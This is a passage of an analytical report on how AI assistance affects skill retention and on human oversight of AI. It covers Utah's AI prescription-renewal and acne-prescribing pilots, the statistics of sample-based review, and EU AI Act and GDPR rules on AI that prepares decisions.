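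According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with the chatbot averaged about 50%, compared with about 65% for the others (p = 0.01). The chatbot group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished the second task and four people without AI did not. The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working alone ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also one of the skills a programmer most needs to check an AI's work.

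The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later. The programmers had also been told to work as fast as they could, which may have discouraged them from studying the chatbot's answers.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler skills with more people. In three experiments with 1,222 participants in total, one group solved problems with GPT-5 and the other without it. In the two fractions experiments, the AI already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems, any of which they could skip without penalty.

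| Final three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test with the AI's answers. The rule therefore removed far more people from the comparison group, most likely the weaker ones. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

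These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. A doctor with a worried patient has much better reasons not to give up than they did. The experiments show that even brief use of AI can reduce people's performance immediately afterwards, but they don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

People may also learn well with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

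### How the learners questioned the AI

Not everyone with AI did badly. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and identified six ways of using the chatbot.

| What the programmer asked for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then explanations to check their understanding | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
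| Explanations of concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Code only | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeated fixes or checks of their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who asked the chatbot only about concepts wrote the code and fixed errors themselves. They scored about as well as the group without AI and took slightly less time than the average for either group. The people who repeatedly asked the chatbot to find and fix their mistakes scored worst, even though they spent the longest on the tasks.

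Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group without AI. The groups had performed similarly on the first test.

In both studies, people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more determined to learn, and would perhaps have done better anyway. Two to seven people per pattern is also far too few for a reliable ranking. To test whether the questions themselves help, researchers would need to randomly assign people to ask for hints or answers.

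Shen and Tamkin also noticed that some programmers spent up to six minutes composing a single question, rereading the instructions and rewriting what they had typed. The researchers suggest that this effort may help people understand the task, and that learning could suffer more with tools that don't require a composed question. If so, framing a question is practice as well as a way of directing the AI. A programmer who picks from a coding assistant's menu would get less of that practice, and a doctor who opens a finished case would get none. The experiment didn't test this, since nobody received questions that someone else had composed.

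### What might carry over to interviewing

None of these studies measured how well anyone interviews. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. Any prediction about history-taking therefore depends on comparison with other skills.

Taking a history seems closest to the work that the pilots found hardest. The interviewer has to remember what the patient has said, notice what doesn't fit and decide what to ask next. A doctor who has stopped interviewing might still ask questions fluently, just as the pilots could still steer, but lose track of which explanations remain possible. The colonoscopy results are a less direct guide because finding an adenoma is more of a visual skill.

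Lack of feedback may be a bigger problem than lack of use. A doctor who asks the sleepless patient about new medicines learns about the steroid and is more likely to ask the next patient. According to Bainbridge, this kind of experience builds knowledge. A doctor who reads the AI's transcript may think of the same question but won't hear the answer unless someone contacts the patient. The clinicians in Boston described their work as moving from gathering facts to verifying them, but they could still ask their own questions and get answers.

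Trainees risk learning to judge an interview by how complete it looks. Someone who has never taken a history from a vague or forgetful patient may not know how often people leave out a medicine they don't think of as regular. But AMIE covered more red flags than the doctors it was compared with, so reading hundreds of its interviews might teach trainees to ask about symptoms that many doctors miss. They could end up with a better list of questions but be worse at following up an unexpected answer.

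Researchers could measure this by adapting Google's simulated clinic. They would have doctors interview actors, count how many red flags the doctors ask about, and then randomly assign half of them to review AI interviews for a year while the rest continue taking histories. At the end, both groups would interview actors again without AI. The test should include cases where the usual questions would miss the decisive fact, because a doctor could learn a standard list of questions from the AI and still be unable to tell when it isn't enough.

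### Ways to keep the skill

The oldest suggestion is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Casner and colleagues recommended that pilots practice more often, especially navigation and diagnosing faults, but neither they nor Bainbridge tested the remedy.

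The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence on whether regular practice preserves skill. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than Bainbridge had in mind, but their detection rate fell anyway. Doctors at the Japanese hospital also worked both with and without AI, and their results held up. If AI caused the fall in Poland, frequent practice may not be enough. Neither study compared different amounts of practice, and a clinic would need that comparison to decide how many patients its doctors should interview themselves.

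What people practise matters too. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that no simulator can prepare people for a fault nobody has foreseen, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. For interviewing, that would mean practising on varied cases in which the obvious explanation is sometimes wrong.

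People who are meant to practice without AI also have to be kept from using it. In their first two pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin told one group not to use AI, but 35% of that group used it anyway in the first pilot and about 25% did in the second. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record people's screens to stop it. Busy doctors might be just as tempted to look at the AI's summary before seeing a patient.

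Another approach is to change what the AI provides. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students through the problems partly reduced the harm. That test involved schoolwork, but an intake system could similarly keep the AI's note closed until the doctor has listed some questions. The doctor would then do some of the work of composing them again.

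Casner and colleagues also suggest training pilots to follow the automation more actively, but they question whether people can do this for long with a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge was sceptical for the same reason. Requiring operators to keep a written log was a common way to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring doctors to tick a box to confirm that they have read the transcript could fail in the same way.

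AI-simulated patients could let trainees practice interviewing more cheaply than actors do, and teachers could present rare emergencies as often as the training required. But the simulated patients would have to volunteer less information than the simulated customers that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested. The steroid should be in a simulated patient's history but come up only when the trainee asks a question that a real patient would connect with it.

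## AI prescribing in Utah, where doctors review samples of the work

The doctors in Google's simulated clinic and the recruiters at PSG reviewed every case before anyone acted on it. Two pilots in Utah also begin that way, but the state plans to move to having doctors check prescriptions after patients have received them, and eventually to having them check only a sample. In the first pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In the second, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne.

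State law normally reserves both tasks for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can agree to relax a rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months. The state then uses the results to decide whether to change the rule.

### What Doctronic's AI asks before it renews a prescription

Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, before the service opened in January. A renewal has five steps:

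1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the medicine and dose. If it can't, it turns the request down.
3. It checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a newer version of the prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, it refers the case to a doctor.
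4. It asks about eight topics: how the patient takes the medicine, what it is for, whether it works, new side effects, all other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health (including any laboratory tests that are due), allergies, and related symptoms.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

The AI must also refer cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest that the medicine is causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

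This list covers other medicines, unlike the standard questions in the SymptomAI trial. Suppose the sleepless patient has an old prescription for doxepin, which Doctronic may renew for insomnia. The AI has to ask what else they take, so there is a good chance they will mention the steroid. If they forget it, the pharmacy check may not help, because the agreement describes that check as a search for a newer version of the same prescription.

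Access to the patient's full health record could fill some of these gaps. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require it, weighing the advantages against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair comparison. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the AI may ask more than a busy practice would.

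The agreement lists 192 medicines. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression, but the list also includes blood thinners and steroids. The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

### A first prescription for acne

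When Doctronic's AI renews a medicine, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient. Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis itself, so it does more of what Schön calls setting the problem.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the intake. Patients pay $4.99, provide basic health information, including family history, and upload photos of their faces in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos and recommends a treatment. Patients then check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to one of Nolla's clinicians.

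According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug, or antibiotics or hormones taken by mouth. Under rules the office calls "hard stops", the system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a condition that makes the treatment unsafe.

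### From every prescription to a sample

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of review for Nolla. The table compares them with Doctronic's original stages.

| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
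| A sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover about the next 500 patients, ending at about the 600th. According to the state's FAQ, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the last stage consists of monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

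According to the FAQ, a pilot like Nolla's can apply for the second stage only after the AI and the doctors have agreed at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". Reaching a certain number of patients isn't enough. If there is a severe adverse event, the company goes back to full review.

The state has also tightened Doctronic's first stage. The office now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before it will consider moving that group to the next stage. This is an improvement, because the first 250 patients might have included hundreds of people on blood pressure tablets and hardly anyone on a blood thinner. If the groups are the nine classes on the original drug list, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 renewals in advance to move them all on.

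Doctors who review prescriptions after they are issued are less able to prevent harm. If they find a mistake, they can still warn the patient and correct the system, but the patient may already have taken the medicine.

### What 100 reviews can find

The chance that reviewers find at least one error depends on the share of prescriptions that are wrong (*e*), the share of those errors that a reviewer recognises (*r*), and the number of reviews (*n*).

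*chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e × r)ⁿ*

If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, reviewers who recognise every error they see still have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding none in 100 reviews.

If reviewers recognise only one error in five, because the AI never asked about the decisive fact and nothing in the record shows that it is missing, the chance that they recognise at least one error falls to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. The one in five is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

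By the same formula, if reviewers who catch every error find none in 100 prescriptions, they can rule out a true error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 2.95%, they would still have a 5% chance of finding no errors. If reviewers recognise only one error in five, the limit rises to about 15%.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of finding an error, all recognised | Chance, one in five recognised | Highest error rate a clean record allows, all recognised | Highest rate, one in five recognised |
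|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 18% | 3.0% | 15% |
| 250 | 92% | 39% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 1,250 | over 99.9% | 92% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The second and third columns assume a 1% error rate. Reviewing 500 prescriptions and recognising one in five errors is about as informative as reviewing 100 and recognising every error.

The whole table assumes that:

- each prescription has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others;
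- each error has the same chance of being recognised;
- reviewers never mistake a correct prescription for a wrong one;
- later patients resemble the early ones, and the AI stays the same.

The second assumption is probably the most optimistic. If the AI never asks a certain question, reviewers may miss the resulting error every time, in which case more reviews of the same kind won't help. The last assumption is also doubtful, because early users may be younger or healthier than later ones, and Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates to its system.

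Adding a second doctor helps less than a fully independent check would, because both doctors read the same record and neither can see a fact missing from it. If each doctor independently recognised one error in five, together they would recognise 36%, and the chance of finding an error in 100 prescriptions would rise from 18% to 30%.

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, which is an advantage here because a reviewer who recognises one error may be able to get it fixed for every later patient.

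Once sampling begins, most patients get no review. Sampling can show that a system is getting worse, but it protects few individual patients. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would contain one of the ten errors on average. Reviewers who recognised one in five errors would find one about every five months.

To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, the state could have a doctor phone a random subset of the sampled patients and take each history again from the beginning. The Doctronic agreement has reviewers judge the accuracy of the medication history but doesn't require these calls.

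### Results so far

Utah's early figures on Doctronic, reported in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), show that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. Only the second figure would meet the 95% standard for pilots like Nolla's, so it matters which one the state uses. Doctronic's signed agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

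Yesil, a doctor who works on health AI, warns that agreement between the AI and a doctor does not prove safety. Both can miss the same thing, and when they disagree, the mistake can be the doctor's.

The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its doctors as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, but it had anecdotal reports that the AI was available at all hours, worked in several languages and sometimes took a more thorough history.

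This is mildly reassuring about a system in which a clinician still approved every request. It is weaker evidence about how the system would perform without that approval, because the clinicians may have prevented some incidents.

Doctronic also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors include its chief executive and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Treating these patients, most of whom presumably had new complaints, is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Fadul says Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. No results from its live pilot seem to be public yet.

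### Limits that work without a reviewer

A short drug list protects patients even if nobody reads their case. If Nolla's AI misreads a photo or skips a question, the list still prevents it from prescribing isotretinoin. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the people who write the list use their causal power in advance, so they don't need epistemic access to each patient.

Steroids can cause acne as well as insomnia. If the sleepless patient develops acne a few weeks later and Nolla's intake misses the steroid, the AI might prescribe tretinoin, and the patient would again be treating the side effect of another medicine. Although the drug list does not correct that framing, it limits the likely harm to irritated skin, some wasted money and a delay in finding the cause.

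The hard stops are less dependable, because many rely on the patient's answers. The rule against prescribing in pregnancy works only if the AI asks about pregnancy and the patient knows they are pregnant and says so. The AI also has to ask again during treatment, in case the patient has become pregnant. The ban on oral medicines, however, doesn't depend on what the patient says.

Doctronic's limits offer less protection because its list of medicines is much longer, and a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. But the AI can't issue new prescriptions, so a clinician must once have judged the medicine suitable, and the sleepless patient can't get a first prescription for sleeping tablets however they word the request. The limit on renewals also means that a clinician must eventually review the prescription.

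The state can also remove drugs from a list when it learns of a problem. It has removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, from Doctronic's list. Each correction applies to every later patient, as it would with an approved list of questions.

Pharmacists provide another check. Doctronic has to label its renewals as coming from an AI, and a concerned pharmacist can send one to a doctor. A pharmacist who knows the patient may notice a drug interaction that the interview missed, which a doctor reading only the transcript could not do.

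### Who is liable for a mistake

Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The FAQ says that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and that every prescription goes out under a human doctor's name and licence.

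In Doctronic's signed agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This makes the doctor's position less clear than the FAQ suggests when it says the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". It would be harsh to punish doctors for renewals they never saw, but under this promise the doctor's name on a renewal is weak evidence that anyone checked it, and the doctor has less reason to demand more checking. The agreement does not protect the doctor from a malpractice claim.

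Liability gives the companies a reason to look for questions their AI should be asking. That incentive is weaker if patients never learn that the AI failed to ask something. For example, someone who bleeds while taking a blood thinner may not suspect that the AI should have asked about ibuprofen.

### The medical board's objections and the replies

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) dates their letter to March, but the state's reply and the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* date it to 20 April 2026. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the board thought the state should have consulted it first. ABC News reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking only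 for himself, said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. The members also worried about automatically renewing medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. It also denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome, and invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

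A doctor's approval of every renewal was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later stages, when doctors will no longer approve every renewal. The state bases its case for those stages on the first-stage results. The board was offered "AI-to-physician concordance rates" and referral figures to judge those results by, but neither would reveal that the AI had left out a question.

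The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June, expressing concern and urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

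Oskowitz told the same reporter that Doctronic's goal is to meet patients where they need care. He envisions AI taking over enough routine work that doctors could manage thousands more patients than they can today. The state also cites doctor shortages and long waits. These are serious arguments, since a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. But a doctor with more patients has less time to question any of them again.

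The board has since gained more influence. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, and Zach Boyd, the office's director, told KSL that board members had been involved in developing Nolla's pilot.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not add another check. It oversees AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts think Doctronic's AI does. The company regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

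## European law on preparing a decision and making it

Utah agrees oversight terms with one company at a time, whereas the European Union sets general requirements in its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Act's rules on human oversight cover only systems that count as high-risk, and an AI that only prepares a decision for a person may not count. EU data protection law treats preparation differently, since a 2023 judgment held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision.

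### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current oversight rules. The provider, meaning the company that supplies a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
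- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

This list overlaps with Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Being able to override or stop the system is a form of causal power, and understanding its limits and output gives the overseer some epistemic access. The rule on automation bias is weaker, because a doctor can know about the bias and still accept a fluent summary too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The division matters because the deployer decides how many cases a doctor must review per hour, which probably affects the doctor's attention more than a warning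 on the screen does.

The item about the system's limits may be the most useful one for AI intake. If the provider tells a clinic that its AI asks only about long-term medicines, the doctor knows to ask the sleepless patient about recent ones. But nothing in the list gives the doctor a way to contact the patient. A review screen with a "reject" button would arguably satisfy the rule on disregarding the output, even if the doctor had no way to find out about the steroid. A regulator could read the general duty to make oversight effective as requiring more.

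Whether the review screen complies with human oversight requirements will depend largely on how regulators test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. The screen could pass a checklist but fail a study of whether doctors notice questions the assistant didn't ask.

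### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment and emergency triage. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

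- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission interprets these grounds narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. Indexing, searching and linking files are typical. A tool that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim may qualify because it supplies only general information, but a tool that evaluates the claim or recommends a decision on it does not.

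A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is only preparatory. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting from applicants' histories who will do well in a job is profiling, but sorting them by age may not be.

A provider can't gain the exemption just by requiring a person to review the output, since the review doesn't change what the system is for. It also can't gain the exemption by splitting a system into parts that look harmless but together materially influence a decision. But the provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, register the system, and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask.

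### AI interviewers in recruitment

The draft guidelines include many examples. The table shows those closest to intake.

| What the AI does | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Schedules job interviews | Exempt |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants | High-risk |
| Transcribes unclear emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not a listed use |
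| Shows first responders where casualties are and their temperature | Exempt |
| Alerts a call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department | High-risk |

None of the recruitment examples is an AI that interviews applicants and gives the recruiter an unscored transcript, as PSG's did in the Philippines. A provider selling such a system to European employers could argue that the AI only collects information and that recruiters do all the assessing. This argument is strongest for an AI that reads out fixed questions and records the answers. The Commission accepts that a tool that spots incomplete forms and returns them to the applicant could be exempt, and a fixed interview is fairly similar.

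The argument is weaker if the AI chooses its own follow-up questions. To ask one applicant about a gap between jobs, it has to judge that the gap matters. A regulator might call that an evaluation of the applicant, and therefore profiling. Summaries raise a similar problem, because under the draft a tool that labels information "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. An AI makes much the same judgement whenever it leaves an answer out of a summary.

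An AI that ends an interview because the applicant lives too far away goes further still. The Commission's draft treats any analysis that affects who reaches the next stage as filtering, which is a high-risk use. An interviewer like PSG's would therefore probably be high-risk, whoever made the final decision.

### Emergency triage and medical devices

In emergency care, the Commission does not exempt AI that judges urgency. An AI that questioned patients on arrival and sorted them by urgency would therefore not qualify for the exemption, even if it made no diagnosis, but one that only recorded their answers might.

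The transcription tool example shows what this line can miss. The Commission lists as a benefit that call-takers would spend less time asking callers to repeat themselves, but asking again is also how call-takers discover that they misheard. If the tool dropped the word "suddenly" from a description of a headache, the call-taker would be less likely to hear it.

Medical devices follow a separate route because EU product-safety law already covers them. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. The exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't apply on this route. An AI that suggests diagnoses, as AMIE does, would probably be a medical device. If it needed an outside assessment, its provider could not avoid the oversight rules by describing the diagnoses as preparation for the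 doctor. Emergency triage software that falls outside this route is still high-risk under Annex III.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, is meant to reduce duplication between the Act and product law. It allows the Commission to limit the Act's duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. A system that is both a regulated product and listed in Annex III goes through the product's own assessment procedure.

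An AI that takes a history but does not diagnose could fall outside both routes. Annex III does not list ordinary history-taking, and whether such software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. If it is not a medical device, Article 14 does not apply to it, although it could fail to ask about the steroid as easily as a system that also diagnoses.

### When the AI Act's rules take effect

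These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

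According to a passage about banks in the draft guidelines, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin need not comply unless their design changes significantly. The same transitional rule could cover intake systems sold before that date.

The guidelines are late too. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish its draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators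 will probably follow the Commission.

### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, arose after a lender refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. It disclosed her score to her and outlined its methods, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

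The Court found that scoring of this kind met all three conditions in Article 22:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, it significantly affected the applicant.

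The Court also considered what would happen if scoring were only a "preparatory act" and the bank's refusal were the only decision. The applicant could not demand that SCHUFA explain an automated decision, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank generally couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could therefore avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

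A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment but sees a practical difficulty. The same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone, but not when another bank treats it as one factor among several. The agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how its customers will use the score.

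### A summary that the professional nearly always accepts

The Court's reasoning could extend to some AI-written case summaries. Suppose an AI interviews job applicants and ends each summary with an assessment of the applicant's suitability, and recruiters reject almost everyone it rates unsuitable. The AI has evaluated people's likely performance at work, which is profiling, and the recruiters draw strongly on the result. Losing the chance of a job is probably a significant enough effect, since the GDPR's examples of automated decisions include online recruitment without human intervention.

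The judgment is harder to apply when the professional also reads the interview. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove reliance, because a doctor who approves 95 summaries out of 100 may have checked them all and found 95 of them good. The doctors in Google's simulated clinic approved nearly all of AMIE's messages but thought half of its plans needed significant changes.

The finding in SCHUFA was about how a low score affected the bank's answer. Researchers could test for the same effect by giving similar professionals the same transcript with different AI conclusions. If the professionals' decisions followed the AI's conclusion even when the transcript supported a different one, they would be drawing strongly on that conclusion.

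A plain record of a patient's answers is less like a credit score because it contains no evaluation of the patient. The AI may still have influenced the outcome by choosing the questions, but the Court had no reason to consider that kind of influence in a case about scoring.

The Court's concern about a gap in protection may also matter less when a clinic runs its own AI interviewer. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and only SCHUFA knew how the score worked. The clinic is responsible for both the summary and the treatment, so the patient can ask it to explain them. If the clinic buys the AI from a company that keeps its workings secret, the patient's position is closer to the loan applicant's.

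Medical summaries would face stricter limits if courts treated them as decisions. The GDPR allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards in both cases.

The main later rulings have also concerned credit. The CJEU decided Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025. Langenbucher and Bauer recount in *Explaining Credit Scores* that a phone company had refused to extend a customer's contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the Court held that an explanation must let people understand which of their personal data went into the decision and how. Such an explanation could show the sleepless patient that the AI had used no information about recent medicines, but the patient would still have to realise that this mattered.

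In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority applied the SCHUFA reasoning to another credit agency, KSV1870. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute, with no human involved in the rejection. That case is much easier than one in which a doctor spends ten minutes on a transcript. The CJEU does not seem to have settled whether a summary can be a decision when a professional reads it before deciding.

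### Whether preparation should be exempt

Supporters of the AI Act's exemption can argue that it keeps the burden proportionate to the risk. Without it, a tool that schedules interviews would be subject to the same duties as one that ranks applicants, because both are for recruitment. Legislators concluded in 2026 that complying with the Act was already more burdensome than they had expected, and simplified the registration of exempt systems. Heavier duties might also discourage a small clinic from using a harmless filing tool that would give its staff more time to question patients.

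The main objection is that preparation can determine the outcome, as it would if the AI never asked about the steroid. The provider also classifies its own system and has a financial reason to find it exempt. That classification depends on the system's intended purpose, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on how people actually use the result. An employer might buy a tool to organise interview notes and later start rejecting people based only on its summaries. Those summaries could then count as decisions under the GDPR, even if the provider had classified the tool correctly when it sold it.

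A test based on actual use would be hard to apply in the AI Act, because providers need to know their duties before they sell a system. Genicot found much the same difficulty in the SCHUFA judgment. The Commission's narrow reading also removes part of the objection, since a listed tool that evaluates people cannot be exempt.

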